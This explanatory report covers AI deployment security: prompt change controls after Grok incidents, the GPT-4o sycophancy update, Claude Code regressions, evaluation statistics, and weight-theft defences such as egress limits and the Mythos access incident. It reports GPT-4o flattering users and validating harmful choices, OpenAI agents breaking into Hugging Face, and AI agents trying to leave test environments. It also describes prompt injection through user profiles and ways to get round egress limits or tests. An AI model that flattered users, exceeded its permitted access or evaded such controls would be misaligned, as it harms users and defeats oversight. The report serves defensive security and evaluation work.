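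| Automatic comparison that raises an alarm | Shortened it | Shortened it | Shortened it if the program read the complete prompt |
| Logged emergency access | No help, since this was not an emergency | Shortened it and identified the person, if they had used this route | Shortened it if one person on duty could have switched off the bot |

A comparison every five minutes would have run 192 times during the 16 hours in July. If the program had also blocked the prompt when it found a difference, replies would have gone out for at most five minutes. A signature check on every request would have blocked them all, but a mistake in the check could also take the whole service offline. A company might start with alarms and begin blocking once false alarms are rare.

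None of these controls stops a change that the company wants. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and xAI changed the published prompt in July. A second approver at xAI would have been reviewing a change that the owner had asked for. Publishing the prompt helps more than access control in this case, because outsiders can object even if employees cannot.

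The controls also do not cover text that users write, which can affect Grok's answers without any change to the system prompt. In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat false accusations against Musk by putting them in their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*.

### Testing the controls

A penetration tester can check all of this without attacking the model. The railway could give its testers an ordinary developer's account on the duplicate of its assistant and ask them to add one harmless, marked sentence to the prompt without anyone's approval. They would try to edit the stored prompt directly, approve their own change from a second account, restore an old version, and alter the code that assembles the prompt. They should inspect the complete text that reaches the model as well as its answers.

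If the testers manage to add the sentence, they leave it there and time how long the railway takes to notice. They can then ask the staff to use the logs to find out who added it, when, and by which route.

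## GPT-4o and Claude Code: reviewed changes that still went wrong

Grok's prompt changes of February and May 2025 reached users because employees bypassed review. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 released changes that made their products worse, even after testing and approving them. Neither case involved an attacker, but the checks that should have caught these mistakes would also have to catch sabotage. If an intruder with an employee's password got a harmful edit into an approved release, the company would have to notice it from the model's behaviour, just as with an honest mistake. Sabotage would be harder to find, because the attacker could study the company's tests and write an edit that passes them.

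### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

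The fault came from training. OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

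OpenAI ran several checks on the GPT-4o update before releasing it. The model did generally well on fixed sets of test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, so they revealed little about whether the model was too nice to ordinary ones. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while.

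No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so managers had good test results to weigh against a few testers' unease. They launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model on those ratings. A model trained this way should do well in the trial whether or not its answers are better.

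By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Doing both was sensible, because the prompt change helped quickly but was written in a hurry and could have had side effects of its own. Restoring the previous version was slower but safer, since it had already served millions of people.

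Afterwards, OpenAI decided that hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems could each block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and user trials look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early-access phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI released a more recent update even though its own tests had found faults. On 29 October 2026, it gave free ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6 Luna that writes shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae reports that this version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's mental-health test also fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 0.97, and if the old score's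 was similar, the drop is a little larger than chance would usually produce. OpenAI published these results and may have judged the trade-off worthwhile, but it had promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026):

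| Released | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, because long reasoning made the program seem frozen | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April, after 34 days |
| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted from sessions left idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper to resume | A bug kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session | 10 April, after 15 days |
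| 16 April | System prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and most final answers to 100 | Coding quality fell | 20 April, after 4 days |

The first change, making medium effort the default, was a decision that Anthropic later regretted. Its tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and it told users about the new default. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that internal tests caught none of the three problems, but they did measure this drop in intelligence. They could not measure how much intelligence users would give up for speed. Anthropic added notices explaining how to switch back, but most people stayed on the default.

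The second was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the cached prompt has expired and the server has to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once at that point. The bug deleted it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster.

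This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few tests wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A saboteur would choose a condition like this one because tests are unlikely to trigger it.

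Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. The reviewer found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 and all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests only during the investigation, when one of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

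Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the usual ones. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the reports did not point to one cause. In some respects, users had better evidence than Anthropic. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ also repeats a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions survived the reversal, but the phrases the user quotes are not the word limits Anthropic withdrew, so they do not show that the reversal failed.

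Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would test every change to the system prompt on each model, keep removing lines one at a time to measure each line's effect, and make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It promised soak periods, broader tests and gradual releases for changes that could make the model less intelligent.

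### Faults in the inference software, August 2025

Anthropic's models had also got worse the previous summer, although nobody had altered the models themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went astray.
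- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed an older fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Sometimes the server never considered the likeliest token. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault, and Anthropic had removed the workaround because it thought the problem was solved.

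Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but its tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules protected users but also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which is a reason to make it easy for users to send in bad answers voluntarily.

Anthropic then promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the live service. Seven months later, its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The 2026 faults, though, were in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so continuous tests sent through the API could have passed throughout.

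### What each release step can detect

Companies catch bad changes in several steps, and each step misses some kinds of fault:

| Step | What the company does | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Runs fixed test questions on the old and new versions before release | Falls in abilities that the questions cover | Faults nobody wrote a question for, such as GPT-4o's flattery |
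| Ablation | Takes one change out of the release and tests again | Which change causes a fault | Faults the tests do not measure |
| A/B test | Gives two groups of users different versions and compares them | Changes in ratings and use | Harm that users enjoy |
| Canary release | Sends a small share of traffic to the new version first | Crashes, errors, obvious nonsense | Small falls in quality |
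| Soak period | Waits and watches before releasing more widely | Faults that need time or unusual conditions | Faults that nobody is measuring |

Ablation is most useful when it starts from the complete release. OpenAI had tested its improvements individually and found each beneficial, but those tests did not show how the changes would behave together. Removing the thumbs ratings from the complete release and testing again might have shown how much they mattered. Ablating a prompt change takes minutes, but ablating a training change means training the model again. Ten training changes require ten runs, while testing every combination would require 1,024.

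A canary release is good at finding errors that never occur in a healthy system. For example, a simple program can count Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after the August faults. Even if only one answer in 1,000 contains them, checking about 3,000 answers will usually find at least one. A soak period gives slower faults time to appear, but only if a person or program uses the system in a way that triggers them. To find the Claude Code bug during a soak, Anthropic would have had to compare sessions that had been idle with sessions that had not.

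Offline tests should also cover every setting that users will have. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it appeared to behave as well as one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan tested only one reasoning model, so the effect may not be general, but it suggests that a company that lowers the default reasoning effort should repeat its safety tests as well as its coding tests. He also found that a single overall score would have missed the change, because it was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

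Rollback limits how long a fault lasts but does not detect it. It requires an earlier version that still works with the current software and a trigger chosen beforehand. For GPT-4o, staff made the decision by judgement over a weekend. A written rule, such as restoring the old version if complaints double within a day, lets the person on duty act without calling a meeting.

Customers can also protect themselves by pinning the model version. Many providers offer a dated model name that always refers to the same version, and a general name that they redirect to newer versions. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 through a general name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A railway that pins the version for its refund assistant can test the next version before switching to it.

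Pinning fixes a model's weights but not the inference software. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number, yet in August 2025 a faulty software release degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Providers also retire old versions, so the railway can postpone a change of model but not indefinitely. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, while it was releasing GPT-6.2, and that some users complained that the replacement was worse.

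### How many trials it takes to notice a small fall

Suppose the railway's assistant handles 70% of test conversations correctly, and a new system prompt lowers this to 67%. Three more passengers in every hundred would get a wrong answer. A tester who tries each version on 100 conversations will probably not notice the drop, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two such scores by more than six points.

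To calculate how many trials are enough, the tester has to choose two error rates. The 5% significance level means that if the versions are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the fall is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The usual formula, which Select Statistics prints with its online calculator, gives the number of independent trials for each version:

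n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 70% and 67%, (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2211 = 0.4311, and the squared difference is 0.03² = 0.0009. So n is about 3,750 for each version, or 7,500 conversations in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a fall half as large needs roughly four times as many trials. Larger differences need far fewer trials. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives 796 observations per group for detecting a difference between 50% and 57%.

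The same formula shows what a smaller test can do:

| Trials per version | Chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% | Smallest fall from 70% that it detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 19 points |
| 500 | 17% | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 30% | 6 points |
| 3,750 | 80% | 3 points |

A company that tests each release on 100 tasks can truthfully report no significant regression after nearly every change, including the bad ones. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. A second safeguard is to compare each release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. If ten releases in a row each lose one point, none of the comparisons with the previous release is likely to detect the loss, but a 1,000-trial comparison with the older version would very probably detect the total loss of ten points.

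Anthropic does not give the scores or the number of tasks behind the 3% drop it reports, so outsiders cannot tell how certain the drop was. Reverting the prompt immediately was still reasonable, because shorter answers are a small benefit and the instruction could easily have been restored if the drop turned out to be chance.

### Repeated runs and other traps

The 3,750 trials have to be independent, and repeating the same few tasks does not make them independent. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, has 89 tasks. Running each 42 times gives 3,738 results, but if the new prompt hurts a kind of task that the 89 leave out, more repetitions will not show it. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, compared adjacent agents in the test's ranking and found that 24 of the 25 gaps were essentially noise.

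In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much repeating questions helps a tester detect differences. Under his assumptions, the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect by asking 198 questions once each is 13.2 points. Asking each question ten times lowers this to 7.5 points. By his formula, even endless repetition would lower it only to about 6.6 points, so detecting smaller differences requires new questions. He also measured the effect of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, the true uncertainty was about three times the estimate that ignored these groups.

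Testing both versions on the same questions helps, because some questions are hard for both and the tester can compare the versions question by question. Miller calculates that 969 questions can then detect a three-point difference if the tester knows each model's average score on each question exactly. With only one randomly sampled answer per question, his formula requires four times as many, about the same as the 3,750 above. Fewer may be enough for two versions that differ by one line of a prompt, since they may agree on more questions than his example assumes. Miller considers it a mistake to turn off the model's randomness to avoid sampling noise, because doing so can make scores vary more from question to question and tests a setting that customers may not use.

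Equipment can also make scores appear to fall. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing resources given to an agent could move its score by several percentage points, as much as the fall a tester might be looking for. The old and new versions should therefore run on identical machines, preferably at the same time. Terminal-Bench later adjusted the time, memory and processing power for its tasks, following Anthropic's method. Kaplan's check for such problems is to test the old version against itself. If the scores differ, something other than the new prompt is affecting them.

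Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations at the 5% level on a harmless change, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) presents a free program that corrects for this. When he applied it to nine published scores on a test of 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. A company might block a release automatically only when a result crosses the corrected threshold, and run more trials when it crosses only the uncorrected one. It should still leave room for judgement, since the first sign of GPT-4o's problem was a few testers' remarks.

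These calculations apply to security tests too. Suppose one known attack succeeds against the railway's assistant in 1% of attempts, and a new prompt would double that to 2%. Detecting the increase with 80% power takes about 2,300 attempts on each version. Rerunning each attack saved from the last penetration test once would probably miss the increase.

### Speed of release and length of testing

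Suppose the railway's assistant has 2,000 conversations a day, staff learn afterwards whether each one was handled correctly, and the railway sends a tenth of them to the new version. The old version handles nine times as many, so the railway knows its success rate more precisely, and the new version needs only about 2,130 conversations, which takes eleven days at 200 a day. If the railway divides the traffic equally, it needs the full 3,750 on each side but reaches that number in four days. The equal split also sends more passengers to the new version. If the prompt does cause a three-point fall, the small trial gives about 64 passengers a wrong answer they would not otherwise have received, and the equal split about 113.

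Most products provide less information than this, because few users rate answers and many mistakes go unnoticed. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who points out that a person working with Claude Code can see and correct a drop in quality, while in an automated pipeline nobody notices until several tasks later.

An eleven-day trial is acceptable for a new tone of voice, but far too long for a change that fixes a vulnerability someone is already exploiting. An attacker who can obtain one improper refund an hour will have taken 264 by the end of the trial. Releasing every security fix untested is also risky, since a hurried filter might block honest passengers or create another vulnerability.

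The railway can avoid much of this conflict by putting urgent fixes in ordinary code where possible. A programmer can test a new check in the refund tool in an hour and release it the same day. A change to the model's instructions, filter or version needs the longer test and should go out separately. If the railway releases both together and the new prompt has to be withdrawn, rolling back the release will also reopen the security hole.

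Where no such check is possible, as with dangerous medical advice, the company can test the fix briefly for serious faults, release it to everyone, and run the longer comparison afterwards on live traffic. It needs to choose a fallback in advance, because the previous version still has the original fault. Switching off the affected function for a few days may be better than restoring that version.

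Long testing also has drawbacks when nothing is urgent. Users keep the worse model while a better one waits, and staff who face a two-week trial for a one-word correction will look for a way round it. A company can match the test to the risk, with an hour for a spelling correction and a soak period of a week or more for anything that changes how the model reasons or what it may do. But the risk can be hard to judge in advance. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, and Anthropic's word limit looked like a matter of style. The person who wants the change should therefore not decide how much testing it gets.

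## Protecting weights and restricted models: Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and the Mythos Preview access

A company can roll back a bad prompt or a worse model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it cannot undo the theft of its weights. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring, and the provider cannot update that copy or cut off access to it. A company can also lose control of a model without the theft of its weights, if outsiders get into an account that has access to the model. This happened to Anthropic in April 2026, and guarding against it takes different controls.

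Stealing weights is attractive because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that a thief could generate a thousand tokens for less than half a cent. It counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Why a running model exposes its weights

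Encryption protects weights on a disk and in transit between machines, but a chip needs the unencrypted values to process a prompt. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model. When an inference server starts, it obtains a key, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory, where they stay while the server runs. An intruder who takes over the server, as Wiz showed was possible with NVIDIA's Triton, can copy them from there. A popular service runs many such servers, each with all or part of the weights in memory.

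Model weights are harder to protect in production than in storage. At its strictest security level, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, except in production, because users have to reach the model.

Confidential computing is a partial remedy, in which hardware decrypts data only inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before the server receives the decryption key, the chip proves with a digital signature that it is running approved software. An intruder with administrator rights would see only encrypted data, although a flaw in the approved software could still let someone in. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production.

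Companies that rent a model, such as the railway, have no weights to protect. A bank that runs an openly published model gains nothing by hiding its copy, since anyone can download the same file. If the bank has trained the model further on customers' records, it should protect the new weights, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, exploiting unpatched software and using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. It then estimated which attackers could use each method and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system should be able to withstand. AI companies' later policies refer to these levels.

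| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | More than one person authorises sensitive access; staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
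| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; limits on the output rate, built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as guidance, not as a standard that a company can pass. It warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. For example, a company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if it has forgotten about a second copy.

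The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about basic questions at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or unworkable.

### What Anthropic added in May 2025

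Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and applies them according to what a model can do. The security part of the third level, ASL-3, protects the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could not rule out this ability in Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. The company had added more than 100 security controls, and the report describes four of them in some detail.

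Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval when they request access, which expires automatically. A thief with one employee's password and laptop would still need a colleague's approval. The control is weaker if colleagues approve requests without reading them. People also cannot approve every restart of an inference server, so the servers need a separate rule for fetching weights automatically, which an intruder may find easier to abuse.

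Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting on its employees' devices, which means they run only programs on an approved list. Ordinary antivirus software blocks only programs it recognises as malicious. With allowlisting, if an employee opens an infected attachment, the malicious program does not start. Anthropic claims only that this blocks less sophisticated malware. An attacker may still be able to hijack an approved program, such as a browser with an unpatched flaw.

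Changes to the code that handles weights and security now need a digital signature from the author, and some parts need extra reviews. Critical files also have a named team responsible for them. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This limit seems sensible, since automated review missed the Claude Code bug of March 2026.

The fourth control, a limit on outgoing data, is the one Anthropic considers more unusual.

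### Working out an egress limit

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network. It works for weights because they are very large, while a model's answers are small. Anthropic expects its limits will eventually be low enough that a thief who had broken into much of the system would still probably be noticed before getting all the weights out.

If the weights take up 1 terabyte, copying them out at a limit of 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. The limit helps only if someone notices the theft within that time and can block the connection.

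A lower limit would give the defenders more time, but the service also has to send its answers. A provider that sends a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends 4 megabytes a second. In about three days, its customers receive as much data as the weights contain. The provider cannot set a single limit for all outgoing traffic below 4 megabytes a second without cutting customers off. If it allows 5 megabytes a second to leave room for busy periods, a thief can use the spare megabyte a second to copy the whole model in under 12 days. Someone who watched only total traffic might mistake the theft for higher customer demand.

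The provider therefore needs a limit for each route by which data can leave. With invented but plausible figures, it might set these:

| Route | Limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one customer account | 1,000 tokens (4 kilobytes) a second | About 8 years |
| Engineers' remote sessions | 50 kilobytes a second | About 230 days |
| Logs sent to a monitoring service | 200 kilobytes a second | About 58 days |
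| Copies of weights to another data centre | Closed except during an approved transfer | None outside the approved time |

The provider needs the last route to move the weights whenever it releases a new model. The route should open only for one transfer to one address, after two people have approved it. The limit on answers also has to apply across related accounts, because an intruder who controlled the server and could hide pieces of the weights in replies to 100 accounts would need 29 days to extract them, instead of eight years with one account.

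Thieves can also shrink a model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At 10 megabytes a second, transferring the smaller copy would take about seven hours. So a provider should set its transfer limits for the smallest copy still worth stealing.

Egress limits do little to protect smaller secrets, such as source code and access keys. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, that someone can pass on some valuable research techniques in a short conversation. Egress limits also do not stop a person from carrying a disk out of the building. A competitor can copy a model by collecting its answers, without needing the weights.

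The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on output. Some called them an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because a company could apply the limits in different places. A server that only answers questions sends little data, while researchers often need to move large files between machines.

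Anthropic described its own limits in 2025 as preliminary and did not publish the rates. It found that setting limits had one immediate benefit, which was forcing it to work out where its data was going.

A penetration tester can check such limits without touching the real weights by placing a file of random numbers of the same size on the protected network and trying to send it out by each route. The tester records how much data left before an alarm sounded and how long the staff took to stop the transfer. RAND includes attempts of this kind among its measures for SL4.

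### Who was outside the standard

Anthropic meant ASL-3 security to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, reasoning that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

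Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to withstand insider threats in general. Anthropic's two-party control makes theft harder for one such employee acting alone. The company said it would keep improving its protection against these insiders, but did not claim that its controls were enough.

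In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind these levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had previously committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this commitment with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take but does not promise to take alone.

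Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The industry list includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help experts create new biological weapons or could greatly speed up AI research. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research projects and complete logs of its important development work, which it would search for signs of misconduct by employees or AI systems. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

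The rewrite removed a commitment that would have forced Anthropic to choose between stronger security and further development, but it did not lower the protection the company already had. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

### The Mythos Preview access, April 2026

According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its ability to attack computer systems. A limited number of companies were to test it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

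Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Other reports, such as Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), repeat Bloomberg's findings, so they add little evidence.

SiliconANGLE says the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) says the group also guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The two accounts are consistent if the contractor's credentials let the group log in and the guess told it which address to use.

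Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. According to Fortune, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story and, by the group's own account, had not used the model for cyberattacks. These statements date from the first days of the investigation.

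None of the reports says that anyone took the weights. The difference matters because it determines what Anthropic could do next:

| | Using the model through someone's account | Having a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company end it? | Yes, by cancelling the access | No |
| Do filters and monitoring apply? | Yes, unless the account is exempt | No |
| Can the outsider train away the model's refusals? | No | Yes, probably without much difficulty |
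| What limits the amount of use? | The provider's rate limits | The thief's own computers |
| Can the company see what happened? | Yes, if it kept logs | Only up to the theft |

Unauthorised use can still do lasting harm. If the group had asked the model to find flaws in a browser, it would have kept the answers after Anthropic cancelled its access. Under ASL-3, Anthropic can also exempt vetted customers from some of its filters, so whoever steals such a customer's login gets a less restricted model. The April reports do not say whether the contractor's account had any exemptions.

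### Controls on contractors' access

The controls on weights would not have stopped this group, because it did not need a colleague's approval to load weights or permission to run an unfamiliar program, and the model's answers were too small to trigger an egress limit. The relevant rules are in Anthropic's ASL-3 report, which requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including multifactor authentication, role-based access, audit logs, and approval of access to deployed models. Nobody has publicly said whether these rules covered this contractor's systems, or whether the contractor followed them.

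If the press accounts are right, the most useful control would have been to check each person's permission for each model. A contractor's employee assigned to evaluate one model would then have been refused access to every other model, even with the correct address. An unpublished address is weak protection, as the leaked name in Triton showed.

A provider can also make a login harder to share by requiring a physical security key and accepting requests only from the contractor's managed computers. A forum member could still have run other people's requests on his own work computer, and only monitoring would catch that.

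The logs might show an account used for many hours a day, in several people's writing styles, for tasks unrelated to the contractor's work. A filter that detected only cyberattacks would have missed a group that avoided them. Anthropic referred to "a report claiming" the access, so it may have learned of the access from journalists, though it could already have been investigating. Either way, the group appears to have used the model for two weeks.

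The railway could face the same risk on a smaller scale if it hired an agency to test a new assistant that can see staff records and is hosted at an unpublished address. A penetration tester with an ordinary agency account could try to reach the assistant without being assigned to it, log in from a second computer, and try again after the assignment ends. The tester should also ask the agency to list everyone who has used the account, then compare the list with the railway's logs.

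### What OpenAI required before work on Astra went on

Four months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

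OpenAI said it was introducing stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations testing the model, the kind of access whose security had failed at Anthropic.

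OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes a further delay. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back larger training runs for future versions longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It then confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with the advanced cybersecurity functions initially limited to a small group of testers.

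OpenAI tied its controls to particular work and stopped that work until they were in place, which is a stronger use of security requirements than a general promise to improve. But it said much less than Anthropic had about what the controls were. It did not describe its encryption, give an egress limit or say which attackers it expected its weight protections to withstand.

According to the September post, Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it acted without authorisation. OpenAI's main protections against malicious users are refusals and filters, which would not stop someone running a stolen copy. Isolation and limits on network access help with both dangers because they restrict intruders trying to take data out and AI agents trying to leave their test environment.

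### Can a laboratory keep out a state?

Critics say that AI laboratories could not protect their weights from a determined government. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart says that developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expects companies to confine them to data centres in time. Any company that still keeps weights on researchers' machines fails RAND's SL2, a security level meant only to stop professionals making a moderate effort. Thiergart does not name the companies, so her remark does not show how common the practice is.

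RAND cites more general evidence. Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security, and state-backed intruders often stay in a network undetected for years. In 2024 RAND judged that ready-made products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

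Anthropic (2026) cites that passage to defend its new policy. It argues that one company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it could have written easy requirements for its higher levels and then met them, but chose to admit the difficulty.

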